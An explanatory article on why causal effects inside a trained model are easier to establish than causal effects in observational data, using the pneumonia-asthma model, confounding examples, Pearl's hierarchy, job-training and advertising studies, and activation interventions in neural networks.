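# Causal relationships inside a trained model and causal relationships in data: why the first are simpler to find

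## What are the two causal questions, and how can their answers differ?

A trained model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a patient's record or a sentence, into an output, such as a risk score or a next word. A training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs fit past examples. We can ask two kinds of causal question about such a model. The first is what in the input or the internal computation makes the model give a particular output. The second is what in the world produced the patterns in the examples it learned from.

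The question about the model is usually easier to answer, because anyone who has the model can change something in it and run it again. A correct answer about the model can still be misleading about the world, as happened with a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia.

### The pneumonia model and the asthma field

In the mid-1990s, a research project compared machine learning methods for estimating each pneumonia patient's probability of death from hospital records, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks did best. On one dataset they scored 0.86 on a measure of how well a method ranks patients by risk, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Logistic regression, a much simpler method, scored 0.77. The team nevertheless judged the networks too risky to use on patients. As Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) recount in *Intelligible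 Models for HealthCare*, a rule-based system in the same project had learned that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying than pneumonia patients in general.

The rule matched a real pattern in the records. Doctors usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment there worked so well that fewer of them died. Caruana (2017), in *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling*, adds that people with asthma tend to seek care sooner.

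Two decades later Caruana and colleagues went back to one of the datasets, with 14,199 patients, 46 fields for each patient and a death rate of 10.86 per cent. They trained an additive model, which gives every field its own score, adds the scores together (with a few extra scores for pairs of fields) and converts the total into a probability:

log odds of death = baseline + score(age) + score(asthma) + … + scores for pairs

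The score for asthma again came out negative.

For the model, the question is whether changing the asthma field changes the output. To find out, we can take one patient's record, switch asthma from 0 to 1, leave the other 45 fields alone and run the model again. The scores that do not involve asthma cancel, so the difference between the two outputs is the effect of the field. If asthma took 0.3 off the total (an invented figure), a patient whose total was −2.2, which is a 10 per cent risk of death, would drop to −2.5, or about 7.6 per cent. It is true, as a causal statement about this model, that asthma lowers the predicted risk.

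The same edit works on a neural network, even though it has no separate asthma score to read off. The team in the 1990s took it as certain that their networks had learned the asthma pattern, and they could have checked by switching the asthma field and rerunning the networks. That check would not have removed their main worry, which was about patterns nobody had thought to check. For example, pregnant women might also have received aggressive treatment, and a network might have learned to recommend sending them home.

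The question about the patients is whether having asthma changes a person's chance of dying of pneumonia. Caruana and colleagues state that asthmatics have a much higher risk if they are not in hospital. Editing records and rerunning the model would never reveal this. None of the 46 fields records what treatment the patient got, so there is no field to set to "sent home".

"The effect of asthma" can mean two things here. Under the hospitals' usual practice, asthma may really have reduced deaths, because it led to better care. With care held equal, it presumably increased them. Tal (2023), in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, argues that physicians wanted to know the risk with care held equal, while the labels in the data recorded deaths under the care that patients actually received. Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2023), in *Why Do Probabilistic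 Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?*, make the same point by distinguishing two questions. The original researchers had trained their model to estimate survival with usual inpatient care, but wanted to use it to estimate survival at home. They stated their assumption that the two would be close for low-risk patients, but it failed for patients with asthma. Lasko and colleagues therefore object to the common account in which the algorithm made a mistake, because it estimated what could be estimated from its data. Consistent with this, Caruana says in his slides that the model suits a health insurer as it stands but needs repair before a hospital uses it for admissions.

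*Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) describes a later additive model that also predicts lower risk for patients with asthma. An editor can set the model's asthma score to zero, so that it predicts average risk for these patients. After that edit, switching the asthma field no longer lowers the prediction. The edit changes the answer to the causal question about the model, even though the disease is the same.

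The intensive-care explanation came from conversations with physicians, and Tal calls it only the likely cause. *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients* reports that, among 2,469 intensive-care patients with severe sepsis, 21.6 per cent of those with stable asthma died within 28 days, compared with 34.4 per cent of those without asthma. Sepsis is a different condition, but all of these patients were already in intensive care, so admission alone cannot explain the gap. Perhaps doctors admit asthmatics at an earlier stage of illness. The death rates alone do not establish the cause, as is usual with causal questions about the world.

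### The terms, with the pneumonia case as the example

The *data-generating process* is the real-world mechanism that produced the records in a dataset. For the pneumonia data, it includes the infection, the patients' lungs, the doctors' admission decisions and the clerks' recording habits. Caruana and colleagues found that 91 per cent of the records had a heart rate of zero, because the hospitals coded a normal or unmeasured rate as zero.

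A *structural causal model* is a set of variables, each computed by a function of its direct causes, with outside inputs that the model does not explain. Tal sketches one for healthcare with patient features, care and outcome as its variables. Applied to asthma, it has two lines:

care = f(asthma, u₁)

death = g(asthma, care, u₂)

The outside input u₁ stands for all other influences on the doctors, such as how many beds are free, and u₂ for all other influences on survival. Asthma affects death both directly and through care. Unlike the pneumonia predictor, a structural causal model is a claim about how the world works. Emmert-Streib, Yli-Harja and Dehmer (2020), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, make this distinction between explanatory models, which give a causal account of how the data arose, and predictive models, which only forecast. They add that building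 an explanatory model usually requires experimental data as well as observations.

An *intervention*, written do(X = x), sets a variable to a value regardless of its usual causes. In the two lines above, do(care = home) replaces the function f with "home". P(death | do(care = home)) is the death rate if everyone went home, including the gravely ill. It differs from P(death | care = home), which is the death rate among the patients doctors chose to send home, mostly mild cases.

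The gap between those two rates comes from a *confounder*, a common cause of two variables that makes them correlate even if neither affects the other. How ill a patient is on arrival influences both the care and the chance of death, so it confounds the relation between them. Care is a result of asthma and lies on the causal path from asthma to death, so it is not a confounder of those two. Tal uses the word more loosely, calling the link between patient features and treatment a confounding factor from the physician's point of view.

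A *counterfactual* is what would have happened in this same case had one variable been different. For example, we might ask whether a woman with asthma who survived in intensive care would also have survived at home. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) describes the standard three-step procedure. Abduction uses what happened to infer the most likely values of the outside inputs, in this case how dangerous her infection was. Action changes the variable in question, from intensive care to home. Prediction then recomputes the outcome with the outside inputs unchanged. The result is only as good as the structural causal model behind it, since nobody can check it by observing the same woman go through the same illness again at home.

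A *forward pass* is one run of a neural network from an input to an output. Each part of the network computes a number or a vector of numbers, its *activation*, from earlier activations. A *component* is a part that researchers can intervene on: a neuron, a whole layer, an attention head (a unit in language models that carries information from one word's position to another) or a direction in activation space (a weighted combination of activations). Researchers can therefore study the effects of changing components as well as inputs. They can set an activation to a chosen value partway through a forward pass and let the rest of the computation continue from there, much as do(care = home) sets the value of care in the two-line model of the hospital.

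### Pearl's three levels

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted causal questions into three levels, which *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) describes as seeing, doing and imagining. At each level, we can ask a question about the pneumonia model and another about the patients.

| Level | About the model | About the patients |
|---|---|---|
| Association, P(y \| x) | Do records with asthma get lower predicted risks than records without it? | Do pneumonia patients with asthma die less often than those without it? |
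| Intervention, P(y \| do(x)) | If we set the asthma field to 1 in every record, does the average predicted risk fall? | If we could give people asthma and keep their care the same, would more of them die? |
| Counterfactual | This woman's record has asthma = 1. What would the model have predicted for her with asthma = 0? | This woman had asthma, went to intensive care and survived. Would she have survived at home? |

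Evidence from one level is not enough to answer a question on the level above. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) explains that each step up requires stronger assumptions or more data, and that answering a question about an individual case needs a fully specified causal model.

For the patients, counting deaths answers the question about association, but the question about intervention needs either an experiment, which nobody could ethically run here, or assumptions about the data-generating process. Feder, Oved and colleagues (2021) stress in *CausaLM* that data alone generally cannot answer causal questions about the world. For the model, a researcher can answer all three questions in the table by running it first on the records as they are, then with the field set to a chosen value, and then on one woman's record with a single entry changed.

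The levels still matter for questions about models. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) works through the case of a language model that refuses harmful requests. If certain activations correlate with refusal, a researcher may say that refusal can be read from that layer, but not that the layer computes it, because something earlier in the network could cause both the activations and the refusal. This would be confounding inside the model. If forcing the activations to a new value changes how often the model refuses, the researcher has shown that the intervention has an effect under the tested conditions, but not that this is the only mechanism of refusal or that it will hold against new tricks for getting round it. The counterfactual question is what change to the activations would have made the model refuse a particular prompt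 that it complied with.

Joshi and colleagues are more pessimistic about counterfactuals than the table suggests. They think most counterfactual claims about language models can't be verified without controlled supervision, because such a claim has to specify what stays fixed. This requirement is no obstacle for the asthma field, since the other 45 entries stay fixed and rerunning the model gives the answer. It becomes an obstacle when we want to change a concept such as honesty, which isn't held in any single entry.

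Interpretability papers often move from one level to another. In a pilot study of 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that 53.5 per cent of the claims used wording that allows a stronger causal reading than the method supports, or 47 per cent after they excused conventional phrases. Language models graded the claims and agreed with one another only moderately, so these figures are rough.

### The effect of the training data

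A third causal question is how the training data made the model what it is. Answering it means changing the collection of records, rather than one patient's asthma field or anyone's actual asthma. Caruana and colleagues mention one such change, leaving out the asthmatic patients and retraining, as a possible repair for the neural networks. An exact answer requires altering the data, retraining the model and comparing it with the original.

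## Why are causes hard to find in a dataset?

The pneumonia records could not show how patients would have done under care they did not receive, and most datasets have the same limitation.

### One outcome per person

*Problem of causal inference* gives the example of Joyce, a patient who can have either a standard treatment or a new operation. She would live four more years with the standard treatment and one more year with the operation, so the operation's effect on her is a loss of three years. If she has the standard treatment, her doctors will observe the four years, but nobody will ever observe the one year. Whichever she has, at least half of the information needed to calculate the operation's effect on her will be missing.

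Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this the fundamental problem of causal inference. He writes Yₜ(u) for the outcome that a unit u (a person, a plot of land, a room) would have under the treatment, and Y꜀(u) for its outcome under the alternative. The causal effect on that unit is

Yₜ(u) − Y꜀(u)

and we can observe only one of the two terms.

Holland describes two ways around the problem. One is to assume that a unit would respond in the same way at another time, or that two units are alike. Someone who flicks a switch and sees the light come on assumes that the room would otherwise have stayed dark. That is reasonable unless the light has been going on and off by itself. Laboratory scientists make the same assumption about equipment they have studied carefully. The assumption rarely holds for patients, because a first treatment changes the person who would receive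 the second, and no two patients are identical.

The other way is to estimate the average effect, E(Yₜ) − E(Y꜀), instead of the effect on one person, using one group of people to estimate the first term and another group to estimate the second. Whether this works depends on how people came to be in each group.

Fernández-Loría (2025), in *Causal Inference Isn't Special*, thinks people overstate how much the missing outcome contributes to the difficulty, since every forecaster also predicts outcomes that nobody has seen yet. He thinks the problem is hard because we see outcomes under treatment only for people who got the treatment, and those people may differ from everyone else. He seems to be right about averages, because missing outcomes would do little harm to an estimated average if they were missing at random. Even then, we wouldn't know the treatment's effect on Joyce.

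### Confounding

A hypothetical hospital has 1,000 severely ill patients and 1,000 mildly ill ones. Its doctors treat 800 of the severe patients and 200 of the mild ones.

| | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 240 of 800 die (30%) | 80 of 200 die (40%) |
| Mild | 10 of 200 die (5%) | 80 of 800 die (10%) |
| All | 250 of 1,000 die (25%) | 160 of 1,000 die (16%) |

Overall, the death rate is 9 percentage points higher among treated patients than untreated ones, but it is 10 points lower with treatment among severe patients and 5 points lower among mild patients. The overall comparison is misleading because the doctors gave the treatment mostly to severe patients, who were already more likely to die.

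To estimate what would happen if the doctors treated everyone, we take the death rate among treated patients at each level of severity and weight it by that level's share of all 2,000 patients. Then we do the same for treating no one:

P(death | do(treated)) = 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 5% = 17.5%

P(death | do(untreated)) = 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 10% = 25%

The treatment lowers the death rate by 7.5 points. The general rule, with t for treatment, s for severity and y for the outcome, is the *adjustment formula*:

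P(y | do(t)) = Σₛ P(y | t, s) × P(s)

The ordinary death rate among treated patients, P(y | t), is almost the same sum, but its weights are P(s | t), the mix of severity among patients who got treatment t. Severe cases make up 80 per cent of the treated group and 50 per cent of all patients, and the adjustment only replaces the first weight with the second.

*Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (Feder, Keith and colleagues, 2021) derives the formula and lists the assumptions it needs. The treated patients at each level of severity must be typical of all patients at that level, so there can be no further confounder. Each level must also contain both treated and untreated patients. If the doctors had treated all 1,000 severe patients, nobody could calculate the 40 per cent. Finally, the recorded outcome must be the one that the treatment as defined would produce. This assumption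 fails if "treated" covers two different doses, or if treating one patient affects another.

Now suppose nobody wrote down severity. Only the bottom row of the table is left, and it shows a rise of 9 points. That figure is the sum of two parts:

observed difference = effect on the treated patients + difference the groups would have shown anyway

+9 = −9 + 18

Without treatment, 34 per cent of the treated group would have died (800 people at 40 per cent and 200 at 10 per cent). The 18 points are the difference between this and the 16 per cent who died in the untreated group. Holland gives a version of this split for treatments that affect everyone equally. Without the severity column we cannot calculate the 34 per cent, and any value from 0 to 100 would fit the records. Nor do the records rule out that the treatment would have saved all the untreated patients, or killed them all. If we allow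 for every such possibility in both groups, the effect on the death rate of treating everyone rather than no one lies between a fall of 45.5 points and a rise of 54.5. Collecting more records of the same kind would not narrow that range.

Confounding can also make a harmful treatment look good. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) describes a hypothetical population in which doctors give a drug mainly to patients with high blood pressure, and only people with a natural resistance to the disease have high blood pressure. About 74 per cent of the people who take the drug survive, compared with 32 per cent of those who don't. Yet 25 per cent would survive if everyone took it, and 40 per cent if nobody did.

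### Different causal graphs, same data

The adjustment for severity relied on a *causal graph*, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. In the hospital's graph, severity affects both treatment and death, and treatment affects death.

Suppose instead that the clerks recorded severity at the end of each patient's stay, and that the treatment itself made many patients severely ill. The arrow would then point from treatment to severity, but every number in the table could stay the same. If nothing else confounds treatment and death, the bottom row gives the right answer, and the treatment raises the death rate by 9 points, partly by making more people severely ill. The same 2,000 records are therefore consistent with the treatment lowering the death rate by 7.5 points or raising it by 9. Someone who knows when the clerks recorded severity can choose between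 the two graphs, but they would have to learn that from the hospital, because the table doesn't include it.

Those two graphs connect every pair of variables, so they can fit any data at all. A graph with a missing connection does make a testable prediction, but other graphs may make the same one. Take three variables with no direct connection between X and Z:

X → Y → Z

X ← Y ← Z

X ← Y → Z

In the graphs X → Y → Z, X ← Y ← Z and X ← Y → Z, X and Z are generally correlated, but the correlation disappears among cases with the same value of Y. We therefore cannot tell these graphs apart by observing the three variables unless we also assume something about the form of the relationships. Forcing X to a new value, however, changes Z only in the first graph. We can usually identify the remaining arrangement, X → Y ← Z, from data, because X and Z are unrelated overall but become related among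 cases with the same value of Y.

A *directed acyclic graph* is a causal graph in which no chain of arrows leads back to its starting point. Three variables have 25 possible graphs: one with no arrows, six with one arrow, twelve with two and six with three. Tests of independence between variables can at best sort these 25 into 11 groups, and cannot distinguish graphs within a group. The number of possible graphs rises to 29,281 for five variables and about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ for ten. These counts exclude graphs with unrecorded common causes.

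### The causal hierarchy theorem

The hospital example is the normal case. Bareinboim and colleagues' *causal hierarchy theorem* proves that, for almost every structural causal model, complete knowledge of one of Pearl's three levels leaves some questions on the level above unanswered. "Almost every" means that a structural causal model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. Between association and intervention there are no exceptions, because for any structural causal model there is another that produces the same observations but responds differently to some intervention.

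One of their examples has just two variables, treatment and recovery. Half the patients get the treatment, half recover, and the two are unrelated. The obvious reading is that the treatment does nothing. But the same data could come from a population with four equally common types of patient:

| Type | Gets the treatment? | Recovers? | Would recover if treated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | No |
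| B | No | No | Yes |
| C | No | Yes | Yes |
| D | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The treatment would cure only type B patients, and they never get it. Treating everyone would raise the recovery rate from a half to three quarters, while treating no one would leave it unchanged. Yet even an unlimited number of records would look the same as records from a population where the treatment is useless.

The theorem still allows us to learn about causes from observational data, as Bareinboim and colleagues state explicitly, but we need assumptions about how the data arose. In the hospital example, we assumed that severity came before treatment and was the only confounder. The theorem also applies one level up, to experiments. Even from a perfect trial, we generally could not determine whether a particular patient who died would have lived without the treatment.

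### Job training: LaLonde's test

Researchers can check how badly the assumptions fail in practice by taking a randomised experiment, setting aside its control group, and trying to recover its result with observational methods.

The economist Robert LaLonde did this in 1986 with an American programme that gave people with very poor job prospects up to twelve months of training and then help in finding work (recounted in Imbens and Xu, 2024, *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*). The experiment's male sample had 297 men who received training and 425 randomly chosen controls. LaLonde replaced the controls with men from two national surveys, about 16,000 from the first and 2,490 from the second. The surveyed men were older and better educated than the men in the experiment. They had also earned more in 1975, before the training, with averages of about $14,000 in the first survey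 and $19,000 in the second, against $3,000 in the experiment.

LaLonde tried seven regression models, some of which adjusted for age, education, race or earlier earnings. With the experimental controls, all seven gave similar estimates of how much the programme raised 1978 earnings, around $886 for men and $851 for women. With the survey groups, the estimates varied widely and were often large and negative, which would mean that training had cut people's earnings. Tests of how well each model fitted the data did little to show which ones to trust. More elaborate models designed to correct for who joins a programme came somewhat closer to the experimental results, but their estimates still differed from one another.

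Later work was more encouraging. In 1999, Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba took the 185 trained men whose 1974 earnings were also on record and compared them only with similar men from the surveys. Their estimate was close to the experiment's figure of $1,794 for this smaller sample. *A Python Library For Empirical Calibration* (2019) reports $1,571 and $1,713 from two methods that reweight the survey group to resemble the trained men.

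This is weaker support for adjustment than it looks. The experiment's 95 per cent confidence interval runs from $479 to $3,110, so a method could produce an estimate near $1,794 and still be well off the true effect. Imbens and Xu also ran placebo tests, which estimate the treatment's effect on something it could not have changed, such as earnings before the programme began, and should therefore give zero. For these data, the tests generally did not support the assumption that the recorded variables capture all the confounding. Imbens and Xu conclude that observational methods can sometimes reproduce experimental results, and that researchers now have better tools for judging when they are likely to.

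### Facebook advertising: 663 experiments

LaLonde had small samples and few variables. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, had neither problem. They analysed 663 advertising experiments that ran on Facebook in the United States. The median experiment had about 7.3 million users. In each experiment, Facebook randomly chose a control group that would never see the advertisement. Users in the test group could see it, and in the median experiment 77 per cent of them did.

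To imitate a campaign without an experiment, Gordon and colleagues ignored the control group and compared the test users who saw the advertisement with those who didn't. They used two methods to adjust for more than 5,000 features of each user, including age, interests, past activity and Facebook's prediction of how likely the user was to respond. Propensity score matching compares people who had similar estimated chances of seeing the advertisement. Double machine learning predicts both that chance and the outcome, and is designed to limit the biases that flexible prediction models introduce.

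They measured results as *lift*, the percentage by which the advertisement raised the rate of some action, such as a purchase, among the people who saw it.

| Median lift | Experiment | Double machine learning | Propensity score matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early actions, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle actions, such as adding to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final actions, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

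For purchases and other final actions, the better method's median estimate was almost five times the experimental median. Where the experiment found a statistically significant lift, double machine learning gave a significantly different answer in 75 per cent of cases and matching in 91 per cent.

People who spend more time online see more advertisements and also buy more online. Facebook also aims each advertisement at users it expects to respond. Whether a user sees an advertisement depends on an auction among advertisers, and Facebook did not usually keep the details of each auction for later analysis. The dataset had 5,000 columns of other information but lacked these details, just as the hospital's dataset lacked a column for severity. Gordon and colleagues therefore regard the failure as more a problem of data than of method.

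The result does not necessarily hold in other fields. Advertising is a hard case because the delivery system targets likely buyers, and the true effects are small enough for a modest bias to outweigh them. The adjusted estimates were closer to the experimental results for campaigns aimed at a broad audience, and when more users had not seen the advertisement.

### What trials, natural experiments and good assumptions achieve

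In the invented hospital, a randomised trial would remove confounding without anyone measuring severity. If a coin flip decided each patient's treatment, each group would have about 500 severe and 500 mild patients. About 17.5 per cent of the treated patients and 25 per cent of the others would die, and the difference between those rates would give the treatment's effect. Holland explains that the coin flip is unrelated to how a patient would do under either option, so each group's average outcome estimates the whole population's average under that option. This also works when there are confounders that nobody has thought of.

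A trial still estimates an average effect. The organisation that ran the job training programme reported a large benefit for women and almost none for young people, so the overall figure described neither group well. Randomisation also does not define the treatment, as Feder and colleagues note, so a trial that treats two doses as one will not show the separate effect of either.

When a trial is impossible, events sometimes assign treatment nearly at random. If the hospital ran out of the drug for a month, patients who arrived that month would go untreated however ill they were. Comparing them with patients from the months on either side would be a *natural experiment*. The comparison assumes that the shortage had nothing to do with who fell ill, which is easier to defend than assuming that doctors ignored everything missing from the records. Similarly, a Facebook user may miss an ad because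 the advertiser's daily budget ran out before they logged on. Gordon and colleagues point to such accidents as a source of nearly random variation, but their data contained too much other selection for the adjustments to remove.

Adjustment is most believable when researchers know how people came to get the treatment. If the hospital's doctors followed a written rule based on a recorded severity score, and drew lots when the drug ran short, the rule would justify adjusting for the score. When researchers don't understand the process well, placebo tests can reveal that an assumption is wrong, but they cannot prove it right because, as Imbens and Xu explain, no direct test can show that the recorded variables include every confounder.

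## Why are causal effects inside a trained model easier to find?

Unlike people who study patients or Facebook users, researchers who have a trained neural network can list all its variables, because it is a program and they can read every number it computes.

### The network as a structural causal model

The simplest networks pass an input through a series of layers, each of which works only on the output of the layer before. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes a network with three layers as a structural causal model:

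H₁ = f₁(X)

H₂ = f₂(H₁)

Y = f₃(H₂)

X is the only outside input, H₁ and H₂ are the activations of the two inner layers, and Y is the output. The two-line model of the hospital had the same form, but nobody could write out its functions or record all of its outside inputs. In the network, each function is a formula. A typical layer multiplies the incoming activations by fixed numbers called *weights*, adds up the results and replaces any negative total with zero. Training set the weights, and the model's file lists every one. The investigator chooses X, and the functions then determine everything else, apart from tiny rounding differences on some hardware.

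The intervention do(H₁ = c) replaces the first line with H₁ = c, and the computer then calculates H₂ and Y with the original f₂ and f₃.

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) applies the same idea to a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It uses the transformer's computation graph, which shows which numbers the program uses to compute which others, as the causal graph. This graph has more arrows than the three-line example, because each layer adds its result to a running total that all later layers take as input. In the language models studied, the graph has no arrows from activations at a later word to activations at an earlier one, because the program does not pass information in that direction. Anyone with the code can check that these arrows are absent, whereas an economist who leaves an arrow out of a causal graph is making an assumption.

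McGrath and colleagues stress that they are not claiming networks form causal models of their training data. The equations describe how a network computes its output, and they would be just as accurate for a network that had learned the misleading asthma pattern.

### The obstacles, one by one

Holland's fundamental problem was that we can observe only one of the two outcomes whose difference is the effect on a person. McGrath and colleagues define the effect of changing an activation Z from z to z′ as the same kind of difference, for one particular input u:

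Y(u | do(Z = z′)) − Y(u | do(Z = z))

We can observe both terms by running the network on u twice. Holland's assumption that a unit would respond the same way at another time is doubtful for patients, but it holds for a network because a forward pass doesn't change the weights.

McGrath and colleagues gave a network prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", for which the right answer is "baseball". The network scores every possible next word. The researchers replaced one layer's output with the output the same layer had produced on a different prompt, let the later layers run, and recorded how much the score of the network's top answer changed. That change is the exact effect of the replacement on the answer's score.

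The other requirements of causal inference are also easier to meet:

| Requirement | With patients' records | With a network |
|---|---|---|
| No confounding of treatment and outcome | Needs a randomised trial, or the assumption that the records include every confounder | The investigator picks the new value and uses the same input in both runs |
| Both options are possible for every kind of case | Fails if doctors treat every severe patient | The investigator can set any activation to any value on any input |
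| The treatment has one version and does not spill over | Fails if "treated" covers two doses, or if treating one patient affects another | The new value is exact, and one run does not affect the next |
| A known causal graph | Needs knowledge from outside the data | The program supplies it |

Feder and colleagues point out that when we explain a predictor, the causal system is the predictor itself. They compare this situation to a randomised experiment. It has an important advantage over such an experiment, because a network can serve as its own control on every input.

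The causal hierarchy theorem also applies to networks. Someone with only recordings of a network's activations generally couldn't work out what an intervention would do. But someone with the weights has the structural causal model itself, and can use it to answer questions at all three of Pearl's levels.

McGrath and colleagues conclude that the difficulties of causal analysis in networks are "almost the opposite" of those in most real-world cases. We know the causal model down to each parameter, can read all the variables at once, and can carry out many interventions quickly. For example, the model they studied had 32 layers with two parts each, and they measured the effects of replacing each part's output on each of 1,209 prompts, a total of 77,376 combinations.

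McGrath and colleagues instead see a difficulty in the network's enormous number of parameters, which have no obvious meaning. We have all the values in a network but don't know what most of them stand for, unlike "severity" in the hospital example, which we understood but couldn't measure. They were unsure how to group neurons into meaningful units, so they replaced the outputs of whole layers, though they acknowledged that this was probably too coarse.

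Researchers at Stanford AI Lab see something of a paradox here. We know for certain how all the parts of a network affect one another, and a teacher can walk a class through every calculation. But the class still couldn't tell from the calculations whether the model treats all groups fairly or is safe to deploy, because the equations don't contain concepts like fairness and safety.

Exact interventions are also possible only on variables the program contains, such as the asthma field. A text's dialect is not such a variable. Feder and colleagues give the example of changing a text from American to British English, where "colors" should clearly become "colours" but it is unclear whether "congress" should become "parliament". The network's response to either version is easy to compute, but someone has to decide which version counts as the same text in British English.

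### The comparison with neuroscience

Neuroscientists can intervene too, using optogenetics to temporarily silence neurons in a living brain or force them to fire. Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, argues in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) that his job is still much easier than theirs.

A neuroscientist can make noisy recordings of only some of the neurons in a brain, while the animal sees a limited number of images. Researchers often record every neuron in an artificial network as it processes millions of images, and if they forget to save something, they can go back to the same unchanged neurons. Neuroscientists are still working to map the connectome, the graph of which neurons connect to which, and a finished map would not give the strength of each connection or even show whether it excites or inhibits. The weights of an artificial network give all of this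 information.

A trained model can also have far fewer distinct neurons to study than a brain. Image-recognition networks usually apply the same small detector at every position in the picture, so one neuron has many copies with the same weights. Olah counts about 1,000 distinct neurons in the early layers of InceptionV1, one such network, compared with some 150 million in the first visual area of the human brain. A research team could examine 1,000 neurons one at a time.

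Correlation remains a problem even with complete recordings. A neuron that fires at pictures of dogs' heads may be responding to the whole head, or to an ear, an eye or the way the fur parts. To find out, researchers can use feature visualisation, which starts from an image of random noise and repeatedly adjusts it to make the neuron fire more. Whatever appears in the final image is there because it increased the firing. If only an eye appears, the neuron probably responds mainly to eyes. Olah warns that this interpretation depends partly on the constraints researchers put on the image.

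His examples show how selective interventions can be. One group switched off certain neurons in an image-generating network, which removed trees and windows from its pictures. Another made a game-playing agent blind to one enemy while leaving its other skills intact. A third group wrote a large part of an image network from scratch, based on their understanding of it, and spliced their version into the original.

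Finally, every researcher can study the same network. Anyone with a copy of InceptionV1 can examine neuron 447 in layer 4c, which Olah and his collaborators identify as a car detector. Neuroscientists who read about a neuron in one animal's brain cannot examine that neuron themselves, and its discoverers soon lose access to it too.

The Transmitter's *Trading places* describes research on networks' internal mechanisms as a sort of connectomics in artificial systems. The comparison understates the researchers' advantage, because they have a network's complete wiring before they begin. They still have to work out what the wiring does, which Olah calls tricky even with all the weights visible.

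### Why recordings are not enough

A complete recording of a network's activations can still leave its causal structure undetermined. Take a toy network with one input, two inner activations and one output:

h₁ = x

h₂ = 2x

y = 3h₂ + 0h₁

Suppose we had recordings from this network but not its equations. For the inputs 1, 2 and 3, h₁ is 1, 2 and 3, h₂ is 2, 4 and 6, and y is 6, 12 and 18. The formula y = 3h₂ fits these values exactly, but so do y = 6h₁ and every other formula y = ah₁ + bh₂ in which a + 2b = 6. Recording more inputs would not narrow the choice, because h₂ is always twice h₁.

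We can test whether h₁ and h₂ affect the output by setting each to 0 in turn. With x = 1, the output y is 6. If we set h₁ to 0 and let the rest of the model run as usual, h₂ is still 2 and y is still 6. If we set h₂ to 0 instead, y drops to 0. So of the two, only h₂ affects the output.

Other networks could have produced the same recordings and would respond differently. In each of these, h₁ = x:

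| Network | y at x = 1 | y after do(h₁ = 0) | y after do(h₂ = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₂ = 2x, y = 3h₂ | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| h₂ = 2x, y = 6h₁ | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| h₂ = 2x, y = 2h₁ + 2h₂ | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| h₂ = 2h₁, y = 3h₂ | 6 | 0 | 0 |

In the original toy network, x is a confounder of h₁ and y. It sets both h₁ and h₂, and h₂ sets y, so h₁ and y rise and fall together although neither affects the other. This can happen in any network, because all its activations depend on the same input. The intervention separates h₁ from h₂ by creating a combination, h₁ = 0 with h₂ = 2, that no input could produce.

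With only three equations, we could have seen the 0 in front of h₁ and skipped the experiment. The weights of a large network also contain the answer, but one activation may affect the output through thousands of routes whose effects partly cancel. Changing the activation and running the program gives their combined effect.

The difference between recording and intervening matters when researchers interpret attention weights. Attention heads compute these weights, which determine how much each position in a text draws on every other, and many researchers have presented them as explanations of a model's output. Feder and colleagues caution that such explanations can mislead. A high attention weight is only a recording of what a head did, and the head may draw heavily on a word without affecting the output.

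### Averages over many inputs

Researchers can measure an effect exactly on one prompt, but the effect may differ on the next. A claim that a layer matters for recalling facts is about a whole population of prompts, and researchers can test only a sample. Asiaee points out that the average effect is therefore an estimate that needs a margin of error, although interpretability papers usually report a single figure.

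For an effect measured on a scale from 0 to 1, he gives a standard formula for the number of randomly chosen tests that will put the estimate within ε of the true average with probability 1 − δ:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Estimating an average effect to within 0.05 with 95 per cent probability takes 738 tests, and estimating it to within 0.01 takes 18,445. These figures hold only if the researchers fix the number of tests in advance. If they keep checking the result and stop when it looks favourable, they need wider margins of error. They also have to state which inputs and interventions they are averaging over, because the estimate applies only to that mix.

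A medical trial has the same sampling error, which shrinks as the sample grows, unlike the bias from confounding.

### Access to the weights

Someone who can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs can still switch the asthma field and compare the results, but setting an activation requires the weights and the ability to run the model. McGrath and colleagues worked at Google DeepMind and studied a model from the company's own Chinchilla family. Researchers outside a company usually study models whose developers have published the weights, so their exact results may concern a different model from the one most people use.

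### Random sampling in generated text

A language model's forward pass produces a probability for every possible next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. A separate step picks one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. The longer text is the input to the next forward pass. Within a single pass, an intervention has an exact effect on the probabilities. Over a whole answer, however, one different token changes the input to every later pass. If we run the model once with an intervention and once without, the two answers might differ by chance alone.

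Always choosing the most probable token would remove the randomness, but the results would then apply to a different way of generating text. Researchers can instead sample many answers with and without the intervention and measure the effect as the difference between the two distributions, or they can use the same random numbers in both runs.

Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, work out how to reuse the random numbers. The network gives every possible token a score before turning the scores into probabilities. They add a random number to each score and choose the token with the largest total:

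next token = the token w with the largest score(w) + noise(w)

If the noise is drawn from a Gumbel distribution, each token is chosen with exactly the probability the model assigns it. All the randomness is then in the noise terms, which are outside inputs to the structural causal model, so the text follows from them deterministically.

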